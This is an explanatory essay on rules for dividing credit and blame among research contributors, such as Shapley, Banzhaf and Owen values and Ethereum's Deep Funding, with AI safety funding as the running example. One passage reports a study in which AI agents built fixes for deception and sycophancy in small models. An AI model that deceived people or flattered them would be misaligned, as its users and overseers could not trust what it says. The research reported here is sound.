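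A rule can still protect against one of the two, merging or splitting. If a funder always divides the total equally among the listed names, participants can't gain by merging, but any of them can gain by splitting. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) addresses a similar conflict over rebates in cryptocurrency markets and guards against false names, because collusion is harder when participants are anonymous. Research funders have reason to make the same choice, since a laboratory can quickly relabel its teams as separate contributors but would rarely merge with a competitor to get a larger share of one study.

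Sempere illustrates the problem of parasites with a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one version, Peter Parasite hears about it and calls Anna Altruist, who supplies all the money and work. In another, Pamela Philanthropist calls Anna and supplies half the money and half the work herself. The caller and Anna are both necessary in each version, so the Shapley value gives Peter half the credit, the same share as Pamela. Counterfactual impact credits Peter with the whole project.

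A funder can use the Shapley value and still treat the two callers differently. Suppose the project is worth 90, and the money and work cost the equivalent of 40. If the funder first repays everyone's costs and divides only the remaining 50, Peter gets 25 and Anna gets 65 in his case, while Pamela and Anna get 45 each in hers. The funder should also ask whether Anna would have heard about the project anyway. If there was an 80% chance of that, the project's expected value without Peter was 72, and his share falls to 9 before accounting for costs.

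Agency agnosticism is harder to achieve. In two puzzles that Ozzie Gooen contributed to the same post, Emma notices 30 drowning puppies in a pond and saves them by herself. In one puzzle she notices them because Mark is talking loudly on his phone beside the pond, and in the other because a rock splashes into it. If Mark counts as a contributor, he gets credit for saving 15 puppies, although his call had nothing to do with them. Few people would give the rock the same credit, but the value function is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide who or what counts as a contributor before the calculation starts.

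To account for chance, Sempere suggests averaging the shares over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each seemed at the time. A funder could do this by agreeing on the probabilities before the study begins.

### The Banzhaf value

As a way to make cabals irrelevant, Sempere mentions the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power. Like the Shapley value, it averages a contributor's marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition of the others the same weight:

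$$\beta_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

A adds 90 when it joins B and C together, and nothing when it joins B alone, C alone or the empty coalition. A receives the average of these four contributions, which is 22.5. B and C also receive 22.5 each, so 22.5 of the 90 is left over.

If A now lists two necessary teams, each team receives 11.25, and A's total is still 22.5. This works for any two contributors i and j and any value function. Consider a coalition S that contains neither of them. Half of the time i joins S without j and half of the time with j already there, and the same is true of j. Their average contributions therefore add up to

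$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(Si)-v(S)+v(Sij)-v(Sj)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(Sj)-v(S)+v(Sij)-v(Si)\bigr]=v(Sij)-v(S)$$

where Si is S with i added. The right-hand side is what the two would add as a single contributor. Sempere attributes this neutrality to the simple yes-or-no outcomes for which people normally use the Banzhaf value, but it comes from the equal weights. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), no other rule in the family of probabilistic values, which average marginal contributions with different weights, is neutral in this way.

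This neutrality fails when A lists three necessary teams. Its total then falls to about 16.9, so a laboratory that describes its work honestly and in detail receives less. Even with two teams, when A's total stays the same, B and C drop from 22.5 to 11.25 each, and half of the 90 is left over. In other studies, the Banzhaf shares add up to more than the total. The institute that needs one of two laboratories receives 67.5 and the laboratories 22.5 each, which makes 112.5 instead of 90.

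A funder could scale the amounts so that they add up to 90. But then A, B and C would receive 30 each, and A would again get 45 by listing two teams, as under the Shapley value. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) reports the corresponding result for votes that must be unanimous, where voters lose power by merging under both measures. The Banzhaf value is therefore useful only to a funder who doesn't need the shares to add up to the total.

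### Dividing among organisations first

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, deals with A's three teams by taking the organisations as given. The funder calculates it in three steps.

1. List the organisations and the teams or people who belong to each.
2. Treat each organisation as a single contributor and calculate its Shapley value. This is the organisation's total.
3. Divide each total among the organisation's members according to what each adds on average, counting only the orders in which the members of every organisation arrive one straight after another.

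Step 2 gives A, B and C 30 each. In step 3, A's teams come last in a third of the permitted orders, and each of its three teams is equally likely to be the final one. Each team therefore adds the 90 in a ninth of the orders and receives 10.

The elementary projects give a quicker method. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, write the share of member i as

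$$Ow_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\lambda_T}{m_T\,\lvert B(i)\cap T\rvert}$$

Here λ_T is the worth of the part that needs exactly the members of T, m_T is the number of organisations with members in T, and B(i) is i's own organisation. The worth of each part is split equally among the organisations it needs, and each organisation's share is then split equally among its members in T.

Suppose B and two of A's teams collaborate on a study. B and A's first team could have produced 60 without the second team, which raises the total to 90. No single contributor or other pair could have produced anything. B and A's first team split the 60 equally. Of the remaining 30, B receives 15 and each of A's teams receives 7.5. A's first team therefore receives 37.5, its second team 7.5 and B 45. The ordinary Shapley value would give them 40, 10 and 40, so A would receive 50 instead of 45 because its teams would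 count as two separate contributors.

Owen showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three are the Shapley value's efficiency, additivity and null axioms, and the other two replace its symmetry axiom. Interchangeable members of the same organisation must receive equal shares, and interchangeable organisations must receive equal totals. Equally important members of different organisations can receive different shares.

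This disadvantages people in large organisations. Suppose C is a researcher working alone, and each of A's teams has ten members. A's testing team is as indispensable as C, but C receives 30 and the team receives 10, or 1 per person. If the testing team left A and became a separate organisation, each of the four organisations would receive 22.5. A's two remaining teams would also gain, receiving 11.25 each instead of 10. All of these gains would come from B and C, whose shares would each fall from 30 to 22.5.

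Splitting is also still a problem inside each organisation. If one of A's teams presents itself as two necessary halves, A's total stays at 30, but the two halves together receive 15 instead of 10. The Owen value doesn't discourage mergers either, because it treats an alliance as a single contributor. The two laboratories that compete to supply a model to the institute could form an alliance and collect 45, or 22.5 each.

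Lee and colleagues take the opposite approach. They add a fairness condition that a group's value must not depend on how everybody else is grouped, and prove that the group's total must then be the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. If the three teams of A are the basic units, A receives 54 whether or not it presents itself as one laboratory. This makes sense for training data, where each example is a natural unit, but research has no obvious equivalent. Sempere tentatively suggests using each person's moments of consciousness as the unit. This would help with Peter Parasite by giving more credit to people who put in more necessary time, but it would also favour a slow team over a fast one.

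The Owen value seems the better choice if A's management decided whether the whole laboratory would take part, because the teams could not then choose separately. If each team decided for itself, as independent groups at a university might, giving each only a third of what C receives is harder to justify.

### Teams within laboratories within alliances

Some studies have more than two levels, with people in teams, teams in laboratories, and laboratories in national programmes. In 1989, Eyal Winter extended Owen's rule to such structures. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the calculation is again an average over only those orders in which the members of each group, at every level, arrive consecutively.

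Suppose A and B belong to the same national programme and C doesn't. The programme and C receive 45 each. A and B split the programme's share and get 22.5 each, and A's three teams split A's share and get 7.5 each. C receives 15 more than under the simple Owen value because its partners share a sponsor. A funder should therefore include a level only if each group at that level really acts as a unit.

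Every extra level also requires more information about who could have worked with whom. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (2024) proposes simpler rules. One of them divides the total equally at each level, so it needs only an organisation chart. This rule gives the same shares as Winter's rule when everyone is necessary. In other cases it does not account for what smaller coalitions could have done, and would give 30 each to the institute and the two competing laboratories.

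### Copies and false names

These rules assume that the funder knows who belongs to which organisation. In markets for training data, sellers can hide their identity by opening several accounts, or can submit slightly altered copies of the same data. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when contributors add less to larger coalitions, submitting a copy under a second name never reduces their total payoff under the Shapley value. The laboratory that rose from 45 to 60 by listing two interchangeable teams is an example.

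Burnat and Davidson try to detect copies before calculating the shares. Their method compares the submitted data, groups apparent copies into clusters, and treats each cluster as a single contributor. In a simulated market with eight providers, one provider used three names and tried different tricks. The table shows how much this multiplied its payment.

| What the provider did | Shapley value | Clusters from similar data | Clusters from known ownership |
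|---|---|---|---|
| Divided its data among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Also submitted copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Comparing the data removed the gain from copying, but not the gain from dividing data among accounts so that no item in one resembled an item in another. Preventing the second gain required knowing who owned the accounts.

Clustering can also mistakenly group two separate providers. If the payment is then divided equally among the names in the cluster, each provider gets half when both are honest, but a provider using three names gets three quarters. When the simulation wrongly merged data at a rate of 40%, cheating multiplied the payment by 2.46, more than it did without clustering. Allocating by the amount of original data reduced this effect by more than half.

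Charging a fee for each name is another way to discourage an organisation from listing itself as several teams, because each extra name adds less to its total than the last. In the study by A, B and C, a second team raises A's total by 15, a third by 9 and a fourth by 6. If each listed contributor had to do paperwork costing the equivalent of 7, A would stop at three teams.

Safety funders are better placed than data markets because they can usually find out which organisation employs a researcher. They are more likely to face false claims about who was needed. Suppose work worth 12 needed only B and one of A's teams, so A and B each received 6. If A claims that a second team was also indispensable, and the funder counts teams separately, A receives 8. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives a similar example from advertising. It also shows that contributors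 can't gain by shifting credit among themselves if this leaves their joint work with outsiders unchanged. A funder who checks claims about contributions should therefore focus on work done jointly by different organisations.

### Funders, data and earlier work

Even a funder who knows every organisation involved must decide which ones to count as contributors. If the study by A, B and C also needed a grant, adding the grant-maker as a fourth necessary contributor reduces each laboratory's share from 30 to 22.5. This is reasonable in the grant-maker's annual report, because it avoids double counting. But a funder dividing prize money among the laboratories has no reason to reserve a quarter for itself.

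Data owners belong on the list if a study couldn't use other data instead, though money may not be the best reward for them. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) studies groups who train a model on their combined data and receive copies of it as their reward. Copies cost nothing, so the largest contributor gets the full model and the others get weaker versions, according to their shares. This could encourage companies to share records of attacks on their systems, but weakening the safety tools they receive would often defeat the purpose.

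Their own measure of contribution also fails in the study by A, B and C. It is the proportion by which each member improves a coalition's result, with any improvement on zero counted as zero. No coalition of fewer than three laboratories produces anything, so each laboratory's contribution would be zero.

Crediting people for earlier work raises the question of how far back to go. Gooen points out that Emma couldn't have saved any puppies without her parents, or their parents, so a complete list would leave her with almost no credit. His practical answer is to count only what happens after the story begins. For a study, this might mean listing the people whose decisions the funder hoped to influence, and taking existing papers and tools as given.

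When earlier authors do belong on the list, the funder can change how likely each order is, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) does. In the strictest version, the earlier work always comes first. Suppose a published tool is worth 10 on its own, and a new study that would be worth nothing without it raises the total to 90. The ordinary Shapley value gives 50 to the tool's authors and 40 to the new team. If the tool always comes first, its authors get 10 and the new team gets 80, which seems harsh on people whose work others build on.

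The strict order works much better against imitators. If an original test and a close copy are worth 80 each alone and 85 together, the ordinary Shapley value gives each of them 42.5. Putting the original first gives it 80 and leaves 5 for the copy.

### AI agents as contributors

AI agents now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents to each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tested them and read each other's results in a shared forum. Four more agents had reviewed the literature for them. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced human researchers had also submitted ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the humans had no chance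 to revise theirs.

An agent can't spend money or build a career, so its share would go to whoever owns or runs it. Listing the five agents separately would then be another way to split one contributor into several. If anyone could have rented the same agents, the simplest solution is to repay the cost, which Chen and colleagues put at about $4 per agent per hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. If only one laboratory had access to the model, the value function should reflect that, as it did with L's control of its model, and the laboratory should get the credit.

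The 28 researchers are a less obvious case. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. If the funder values only the training methods, the human ideas added nothing measurable as starting points, and the researchers are close to null contributors. But the paper also compares agents with people, which it couldn't have done without the researchers. The funder has to decide whether the 90 is for the methods or for everything learned from the paper.

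AI agents do make one part of the problem easier, because researchers can rerun a team of them with something missing. Sempere remarks that bots, unlike human forecasters, can be given amnesia to find out what they would have predicted with less information. In their work on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the agents closed. Removing the forum reduced this from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

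These differences are counterfactual impacts, since each run left out only one thing. Shapley values for the forum, the review and internet access would require running all eight combinations. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, so one run of each combination would cost under $8,000, plus computing time for training the models. But one run of each wouldn't be enough, since Chen and colleagues ran each of their conditions only once and describe the results as no more than suggestive.

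## Credit and the choice between two routes to a result

A researcher can often reach a result by several routes, some of which use other people's work. An engineer can build on an open-source library or write the same functions from scratch. In 1735, Euler used Newton's identities to find the sum of the inverse squares, and a much later proof uses the Pythagorean theorem instead. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether credit should go only to people whose work the researcher used, or also to those whose work offered another route. They also ask whether a fair rule can lead the researcher to choose the route that is best for everyone.

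Suppose a researcher, Ines, wants to build a test that detects when an AI model is hiding an ability. Her own method would produce a test worth 50 without anyone's help. She could instead adapt a method published by another laboratory, K, to produce a test worth 90. Neither K's method nor her adaptation is worth anything without the other, so the Shapley value gives each of them 45. If Ines wants as much credit as possible, she will use her own method and keep all 50, and the field will get the worse test. Building on K's work gives her more credit only if it more than doubles the value of the result.

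### Why fair rules can reward the worse route

In Doron-Arad and Mossel's model, one contributor is the creator, who chooses a route x from a fixed list. The value function now has a column for each route, so v(S, x) is what the contributions of coalition S are worth on route x. A credit rule takes the whole table and the route r that the creator chose, and gives each contributor i a share φᵢ(v, r), which can't be negative. The rule is *incentive compatible* if every route that gives the creator (contributor 0) her largest share also gives the largest total:

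$$\arg\max_{r}\varphi_0(v,r)\subseteq\arg\max_{r}v(N,r)$$

The condition applies only if the creator adds something on at least one route.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the result on the chosen route. The null axiom is weaker than usual here, because it requires zero credit only for people who would add nothing on *any* route. It therefore allows K to receive credit even if Ines doesn't use K's method.

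The third requirement, submodularity, is a weaker form of additivity. Take two value functions, v and w. For every coalition and route, put the larger of the two values in a new table, v ∨ w, and the smaller in another, v ∧ w. Submodularity requires, for every contributor, that

$$\varphi_i(v\vee w,r)+\varphi_i(v\wedge w,r)\le\varphi_i(v,r)+\varphi_i(w,r)$$

The idea is that overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit when evaluated together. Every additive rule satisfies this, because the larger of two numbers plus the smaller equals the sum of the two.

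Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that when there are at least two routes to a result, no rule for dividing credit can be incentive compatible and also satisfy efficiency, the null axiom and submodularity. The proof shows that incentive compatibility requires credit to depend on the unused routes, which efficiency and submodularity together rule out.

An incentive-compatible rule must consider unused routes. Suppose a rule looks only at the chosen route, and the creator can choose between two. One produces a result worth 1, all of it due to her, and the other produces a result worth 100, all of it due to an earlier author. She adds nothing on the better route, so by the null axiom she gets 0 there. She can't get less than 0 on the worse route, so she has no reason to avoid it. If the rule is also efficient, she gets the whole 1 on the worse route and strictly prefers it. The loss can be made arbitrarily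 large by replacing 100 with a larger number.

For the other part of the proof, suppose Ines builds on K's method. We can split the table into two pieces, one with only the values for this route and one with only the values for her own method, and fill the gaps with zeros. In the second piece, the chosen route is worth 0, so by efficiency the shares add up to 0. No share can be negative, so everyone gets exactly 0. Because the two pieces don't overlap, submodularity implies that nobody can get more from the whole table than their shares from the two pieces added together. Neither Ines nor K can therefore get more than they would if her own method had never existed. But the total is 90 with or without her method, so neither can get less, and her unused method doesn't affect the shares.

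If the rule must also satisfy additivity and symmetry, it can only be the Shapley value of the chosen route. The conflict also affects rules that always count earlier work first. Such a rule would give Ines all 90 for adapting K's method, since the method is worth nothing without her, and she would choose the better route. But if K's method were already worth 60 as published, she would get only 30 for raising its value to 90, and she would use her own method instead.

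### Three ways to reward the better route

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dropping submodularity is enough to avoid the conflict. Their alternative divides the total equally among everyone who could have contributed on at least one route. Ines and K both qualify, so Ines gets 25 if she uses her own method and 45 if she builds on K's, and she now chooses the better route.

The drawback is that if Ines uses her own method, K gets 25 for a test it had no part in. This payment isn't entirely wasted, because K gave Ines a better option by publishing its method, and the prospect of payment could encourage other laboratories to publish theirs. But many laboratories could qualify for payment. If eight more had published usable methods, Ines would get 5 for her own route and 9 for the better one, and a little extra work on the better route could easily outweigh the difference of 4. Laboratories would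 also have a reason to publish barely usable methods, since anyone who could have added anything gets a full share.

The rule works because it gives Ines the same fraction of the total on every route, and any other fixed fraction would also work. Doron-Arad and Mossel mention another rule, in which each person's fraction is proportional to one plus the sum, over all routes, of what they could have produced alone. Ines would get 51/52 of the total, leaving K with about 1 if she ignores its method and less than 2 if she uses it. K then gets almost nothing for unused work, but it also gets little for a method that the better test needs. A funder dividing money could instead give up efficiency, paying Ines half the value on either route and K the other half only if she uses its method.

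The third solution, which worked for U's separate project, is to count Ines's own method as something she could have done without K. Ines alone is then worth 50, K alone 0, and the two together 90. Her share for building on K's method rises to 70, and K's falls to 20.

| Rule | Ines uses her own method | Ines builds on K's method |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the chosen route | Ines 50, K 0 | Ines 45, K 45 |
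| Equal split among all who could have contributed | Ines 25, K 25 | Ines 45, K 45 |
| Shapley value with her alternative included | Ines 50, K 0 | Ines 70, K 20 |

Doron-Arad and Mossel say that their result doesn't rule out using alternatives to define the value function. In effect, Ines's unused method moves 25 from K to her, a transfer that the ban on negative shares prevents in their proof. In larger groups, this solution can also produce negative shares. If a third laboratory contributed to neither method and Ines used her own method, that laboratory's share would be −13⅓, because adding it to Ines and K would appear to lower the result from 90 to 50.

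Like U, Ines would have reason to exaggerate the value of her alternative. The equal split does better here because it needs estimates only to decide who belongs on the list.

### When researchers care about more than credit

In the model, the value function is fixed and the creator acts on it. In practice, Ines may have to choose before she knows whether K's method will work for her. She may also prefer her own method because she already understands it, or K's because it would save her months of work.

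The assumption that she cares only about her own credit matters more. If she also values each point of the total at more than an eighth of a point of credit, she chooses the better route. At exactly an eighth the two routes are equal, since 45 + 90/8 = 50 + 50/8. In the extreme case, with results worth 1 and 100, slightly more than a hundredth is enough. So in the examples with the largest losses, a little concern for the result is enough to prevent them.

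Many safety researchers presumably have at least that much concern. But *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) points out that credit drives hiring, promotion and grants, and a researcher on a one-year contract may not be able to give up much of it. The temptation is probably strongest when the two routes are nearly equally good and one is entirely her own.

### Effort and the choice of partners

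Credit also affects how hard people work. *Credit attribution and collaborative work* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2021) models research teams in which outsiders know everyone's ability but can't see who did what. The outsiders divide credit in proportion to the effort they think each member made, and in equilibrium they guess correctly. The abler members work harder and get more credit on difficult projects, where extra effort quickly becomes more burdensome, but work less and get less credit on easy ones.

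On easy projects, the only consistent outcome in which everyone works is that abler members do less. If outsiders gave an abler member more credit, that member would work harder still, out of proportion to the credit, so the outsiders' guess would be wrong. A draft by Ozerturk and Yildirim (2019), with the same title, gives an example with three members whose abilities are 3.1, 3.05 and 3. Their efforts are 0.40, 0.47 and 0.54 on an easy project, and 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 on a difficult one.

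The draft also finds that to get the best effort from a team, a planner would have to promise *each* member more than the full credit for success. A member who works harder brings the breakthrough forward and saves colleagues from further work, and an ordinary share of the credit doesn't reward this. This finding is an argument against efficiency when the aim is to motivate people. But NBER's *Scientific Teamwork*, a summary of economists' research, warns that if credit adds up to more than one, scientists will write papers together even when they would do better separately.

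In *Who gets the credit?* (2025), Ozerturk and Yildirim add the possibility that team members help each other. Each person's effort contributes directly, and a fraction β of it also contributes through their partner, whom outsiders credit for that part. Abler members get too much credit and work too hard when β is small, but get too little credit and don't work hard enough when it is large. An organisation might therefore want to limit communication within a team. That would be risky advice for safety research, because the model includes only the success of the joint project, not what everyone else could learn from it.

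If a funder could observe effort, the Shapley value would give each member of a pair all of their direct contribution and half of the value from helping each other. If β is 0.2, an extra unit of effort would produce 1.2 and earn the person who made it 1.1. In this model, the Shapley value only slightly reduces the incentive to work, because most of the value of each person's effort doesn't depend on the other.

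Concern for credit can also lead people to choose weaker partners. The draft *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2024) gives an example in which a project owner with an ability of 0.10 can invite anyone with an ability of up to 0.21. She chooses someone with an ability of 0.07, because the best candidate would roughly double the chance of success but cut her credit from 70% to 22%. Like Ines, she accepts a worse result to keep more of the credit. In this model, researchers with higher ability are more willing to share a project because they worry less about losing the credit.

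### Sharing responsibility for harm

Doron-Arad and Mossel assume that nobody's contribution can make a result worse. This doesn't always hold in safety research, where publishing a model or a method of attack may do harm. In *Shapley values*, Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate the language model GPT-2 and release it. The first copy released does 10 million units of harm, and the others add none. As with Newton and Leibniz, each person's counterfactual impact is 0, but the Shapley value assigns each of them an equal share of the harm, 1 million units.

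AI companies use similar counterfactual reasoning. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk of a release as minimal if the same abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

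As with donations, this reasoning is sound once the others have acted. It is dangerous while all ten people in Sempere's example are still deciding, because each can conclude that one more release makes no difference. Suppose each would gain 500,000 by releasing the model. If each had to pay only for their counterfactual impact, all ten could release it, gaining 5 million in total and causing 10 million in harm. If each had to pay their Shapley share, each would lose by releasing it.

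*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) discusses a similar case with 100 fishermen, where the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, so each has almost no blame when judged separately. Friedenberg and Halpern first ask how much blame the group deserves, which depends on how far its members could have reduced the chance of the outcome and how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. They then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among the members. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, the group would deserve little blame. By the same reasoning, the ten people who released the model deserve more blame if they could easily have agreed not to.

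Blame also depends on how much each person would have had to give up to act differently. In another of their examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, but five members vote no. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's blame is about 0.39. A member who would have had to give up a lot to change her vote gets 0.073 of this, and one who would have had to give up less gets 0.120.

Courts don't always divide responsibility in this way. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the people responsible, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. This protects the victim if some of them can't pay. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that shares of blame could still guide how the people responsible divide the damages among themselves afterwards.

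Using shares of blame to influence behaviour leads to much the same conflict as using shares of credit. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) prove in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that no rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and the null axiom can guarantee that people never get more blame for acting in a way that improves the outcome. The Shapley value doesn't give this guarantee.

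Suppose a developer builds an AI system and a reviewer checks it. The table shows the value of the outcome. Thorough checks take time, so they help only if the developer is careless.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Light checks | 100 | 40 |
| Thorough checks | 70 | 60 |

Because the developer is careless, thorough checks by the reviewer reduce the loss from 60 to 40. To divide the blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues value each coalition at the improvement it could have made while everyone else acted as they did. If the checks are thorough, the developer alone could have improved the outcome by 10, the reviewer alone by 0, and the two together by 40. The reviewer's Shapley share of the blame is therefore 15. If the checks are light, these figures are 60, 20 and 60, and the reviewer's share is 10. The reviewer gets more blame for the better choice because thorough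 checks would have been a mistake if the developer had been careful.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid and a second could override it by accepting a penalty. Under the Shapley value, the second agent could get less blame by acting on an incorrect model of the first than by acting on a correct one.

Counterfactual blame gives the reviewer the right incentive, since the reviewer's blame falls from 20 with light checks to 0 with thorough ones. But with thorough checks, it assigns only 10 of the loss of 40. As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that averages over coalitions and divides each coalition's possible improvement equally among the members who could have made a difference. Under this rule, the reviewer's blame falls from 16⅔ to 6⅔, but with thorough checks more than half of the loss remains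 unassigned.

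## Ethereum's Deep Funding for software dependencies

A researcher like Ines doesn't have to record which earlier methods she drew on, but a program that uses someone else's code usually names it in a list of packages to install. In December 2024, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed using these dependencies to divide money among open-source developers. Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs small programs, relies on thousands of packages.

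Buterin's scheme, Deep Funding, estimates how much of the credit for a piece of software belongs to each project it uses, rather than how much each project has contributed to the world. Owocki (2026), in *Deep Funding*, describes the problem the scheme is meant to solve. Projects campaign for votes if many people vote on grants, and they lobby the committee if a small committee decides. Deep Funding instead breaks the decision into thousands of narrow questions.

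According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), the first map of Ethereum's software had about 40,000 links between projects and their dependencies, far too many to judge by hand. (Gitcoin runs grant rounds for open-source software.) Contestants submit computer models that give every link a weight, and human jurors judge a random sample of the links. Deep Funding then distributes the money according to the weights from the model that best matches the jurors' judgments.

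### Sending $100 through the graph

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, define three kinds of weight. The first divides the credit for Ethereum among its main projects. The second, the originality score, is the fraction of its credit that a project keeps for its own work. The Brave browser might score 0.2, because it is a modified copy of Chromium, while Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, might score 0.8. The third kind divides the rest of a project's credit among its dependencies. The share of dependency C is then

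$$\text{share}(C)=\sum_{S}W(T\to S)\,\bigl(1-OS(S)\bigr)\,W(S\to C)$$

where T is Ethereum, S runs over the main projects, OS is the originality score, and W(X→Y) is the fraction of the credit for X that goes to Y.

Suppose someone donates $100 to a graph with two main projects. One is a client, which is the program that computers run to join the network. It has a weight of 0.6 and an originality score of 0.5. The other is a compiler, with a weight of 0.4 and an originality score of 0.8. The client's dependencies are a cryptography library, which gets 80% of the dependencies' share of the money, and a logging library, which gets 20%. The compiler's dependencies are the same cryptography library, which gets 25% of their share, and a parsing library, which gets 75%.

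| | Client | Compiler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from the donation | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Kept for its own work | $30 | $32 | $62 |
| Passed to the cryptography library | $24 | $2 | $26 |
| Passed to the logging library | $6 | – | $6 |
| Passed to the parsing library | – | $6 | $6 |

The client's developers could keep $54 instead of $30 by rewriting the cryptography library's functions themselves, if jurors raised their originality score to 0.9 and did not change their weight. Ines had the same incentive to avoid K's method. But home-made cryptography is often less safe than a well-tested library.

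### Which of Shapley's axioms survive

Nobody in this process estimates what the client would be worth without the cryptography library, so the weights are not Shapley values, though they can match them in particular cases. If a client is worth 100 with a library and 60 without it, and the library is worth nothing alone, the Shapley value gives the client 80 and the library 20, which matches an originality score of 0.8. But if the client is also worth nothing alone, each gets 50. A juror who answers 0.8 in both cases may be thinking of how much code each team wrote.

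Deep Funding keeps the Shapley value's efficiency axiom but drops the other three. Efficiency holds because the weights at each level sum to one, so the whole $100 is distributed.

Symmetry fails whenever jurors prefer a famous project to an equally useful obscure one. The null axiom fails because the usual method of turning ratios into weights makes every weight positive, so a package that adds nothing still gets a little money unless someone removes it from the list. Conversely, Yeung and colleagues propose paying only the top 128 dependencies of any project, so the 129th would get nothing even if it is useful. Additivity doesn't apply because there is no value function, although two donations of $50 are split the same way as one of $100.

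As under the Shapley value, contributors can gain by splitting, here by dividing a library into two packages that each still look as important to jurors as the whole did. The organisers ask jurors how many times more valuable one project is partly to limit this advantage. Splitting can also hurt. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update by the organisers, they mention an analytics project called Grow the Pie that had divided its code into three repositories, none of which was good enough to qualify alone. (A repository, or "repo", is the folder that holds a project's code.)

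### Contests, markets and money

Buterin put up $250,000 for the pilot, with $170,000 for projects and $80,000 for prizes. Half the prize money was for the best-performing model and half for open-source entries. In an early contest, 15 entrants competed for $20,000 by predicting how much money projects had received in past funding rounds, according to Karma, a website for tracking grants. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a discussion thread for a 2025 contest, lists prizes of $30,000 for models and $20,000 for improvements to the contest's design.

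The organisers then ran a trial with 45 repositories and 30 entries. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* publishes the winning model's percentages, so anyone can send money to a single address and have it split in those proportions. Drips runs the payment service, and its own app is the 45th repository.

Entrants in a contest can submit several models and hope that one happens to win. To avoid this weakness, Yeung and colleagues moved to prediction markets, in which people bet on what the jurors will decide. A token for a project pays out the weight that the jurors eventually give it, so its price is a forecast of that weight. The jurors evaluate only some originality scores and dependency lists. Traders don't know which ones, so they have a reason to get all the prices right.

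But traders earn money by predicting the jurors' judgments, so if they know that jurors overrate famous projects, they will overrate them too. Yeung and colleagues hope to avoid this by keeping the jurors' identities secret. Secrecy hides jurors' personal quirks better than it hides biases that most Ethereum developers share.

Prices also depend on how much money the organisers put into a market to make trading possible. If they put in too much, trades barely move prices from the starting weights, and if they put in too little, prices swing wildly. In the trial, the organisers put in about $44,000 and got about $38,000 back, so the forecasts cost them about $6,000. Of the ten model builders whose trading they subsidised, five made a profit and three made small losses.

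The next round, part of Gitcoin's 24th series of grants (GG24), has $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies. Of these repositories, 44 come from the trial. The trial's winning model selected another 80 from a list of 201, and the organisers cut those 80 to 53 and added Deep Funding's own repository. At the time of the organisers' update, the market gave 3.1% to go-ethereum, a widely used client, which would be worth $10,850. With an originality score of 0.8, go-ethereum would keep $8,680 and pass on $2,170 to its dependencies.

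A project could therefore gain $2,170 by pushing the price of its own originality from 0.8 to 1. It would lose money on the tokens if jurors later said 0.8, but in a thin market that loss might be smaller than the gain. Gitcoin lets evaluators' judgements override the prices if it suspects manipulation.

It is unclear how much money has reached projects. Owocki writes that the pilot allocated the $170,000, and the organisers say they used the trial's winning model to divide funds through Drips. But in the same update, they call the GG24 round the first use of Deep Funding to distribute money. They planned to settle that round only after the next series of grants, GG25, and seem not to have announced by late 2026 that they had paid out the $350,000.

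### How often jurors agreed

The contests and the markets both treat the jurors' answers as the truth. In the trial, a juror saw two projects, chose the more valuable one and said how many times more valuable it was. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that 45 jurors made about 650 comparisons over roughly nine months. They disagreed about which project should rank higher 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

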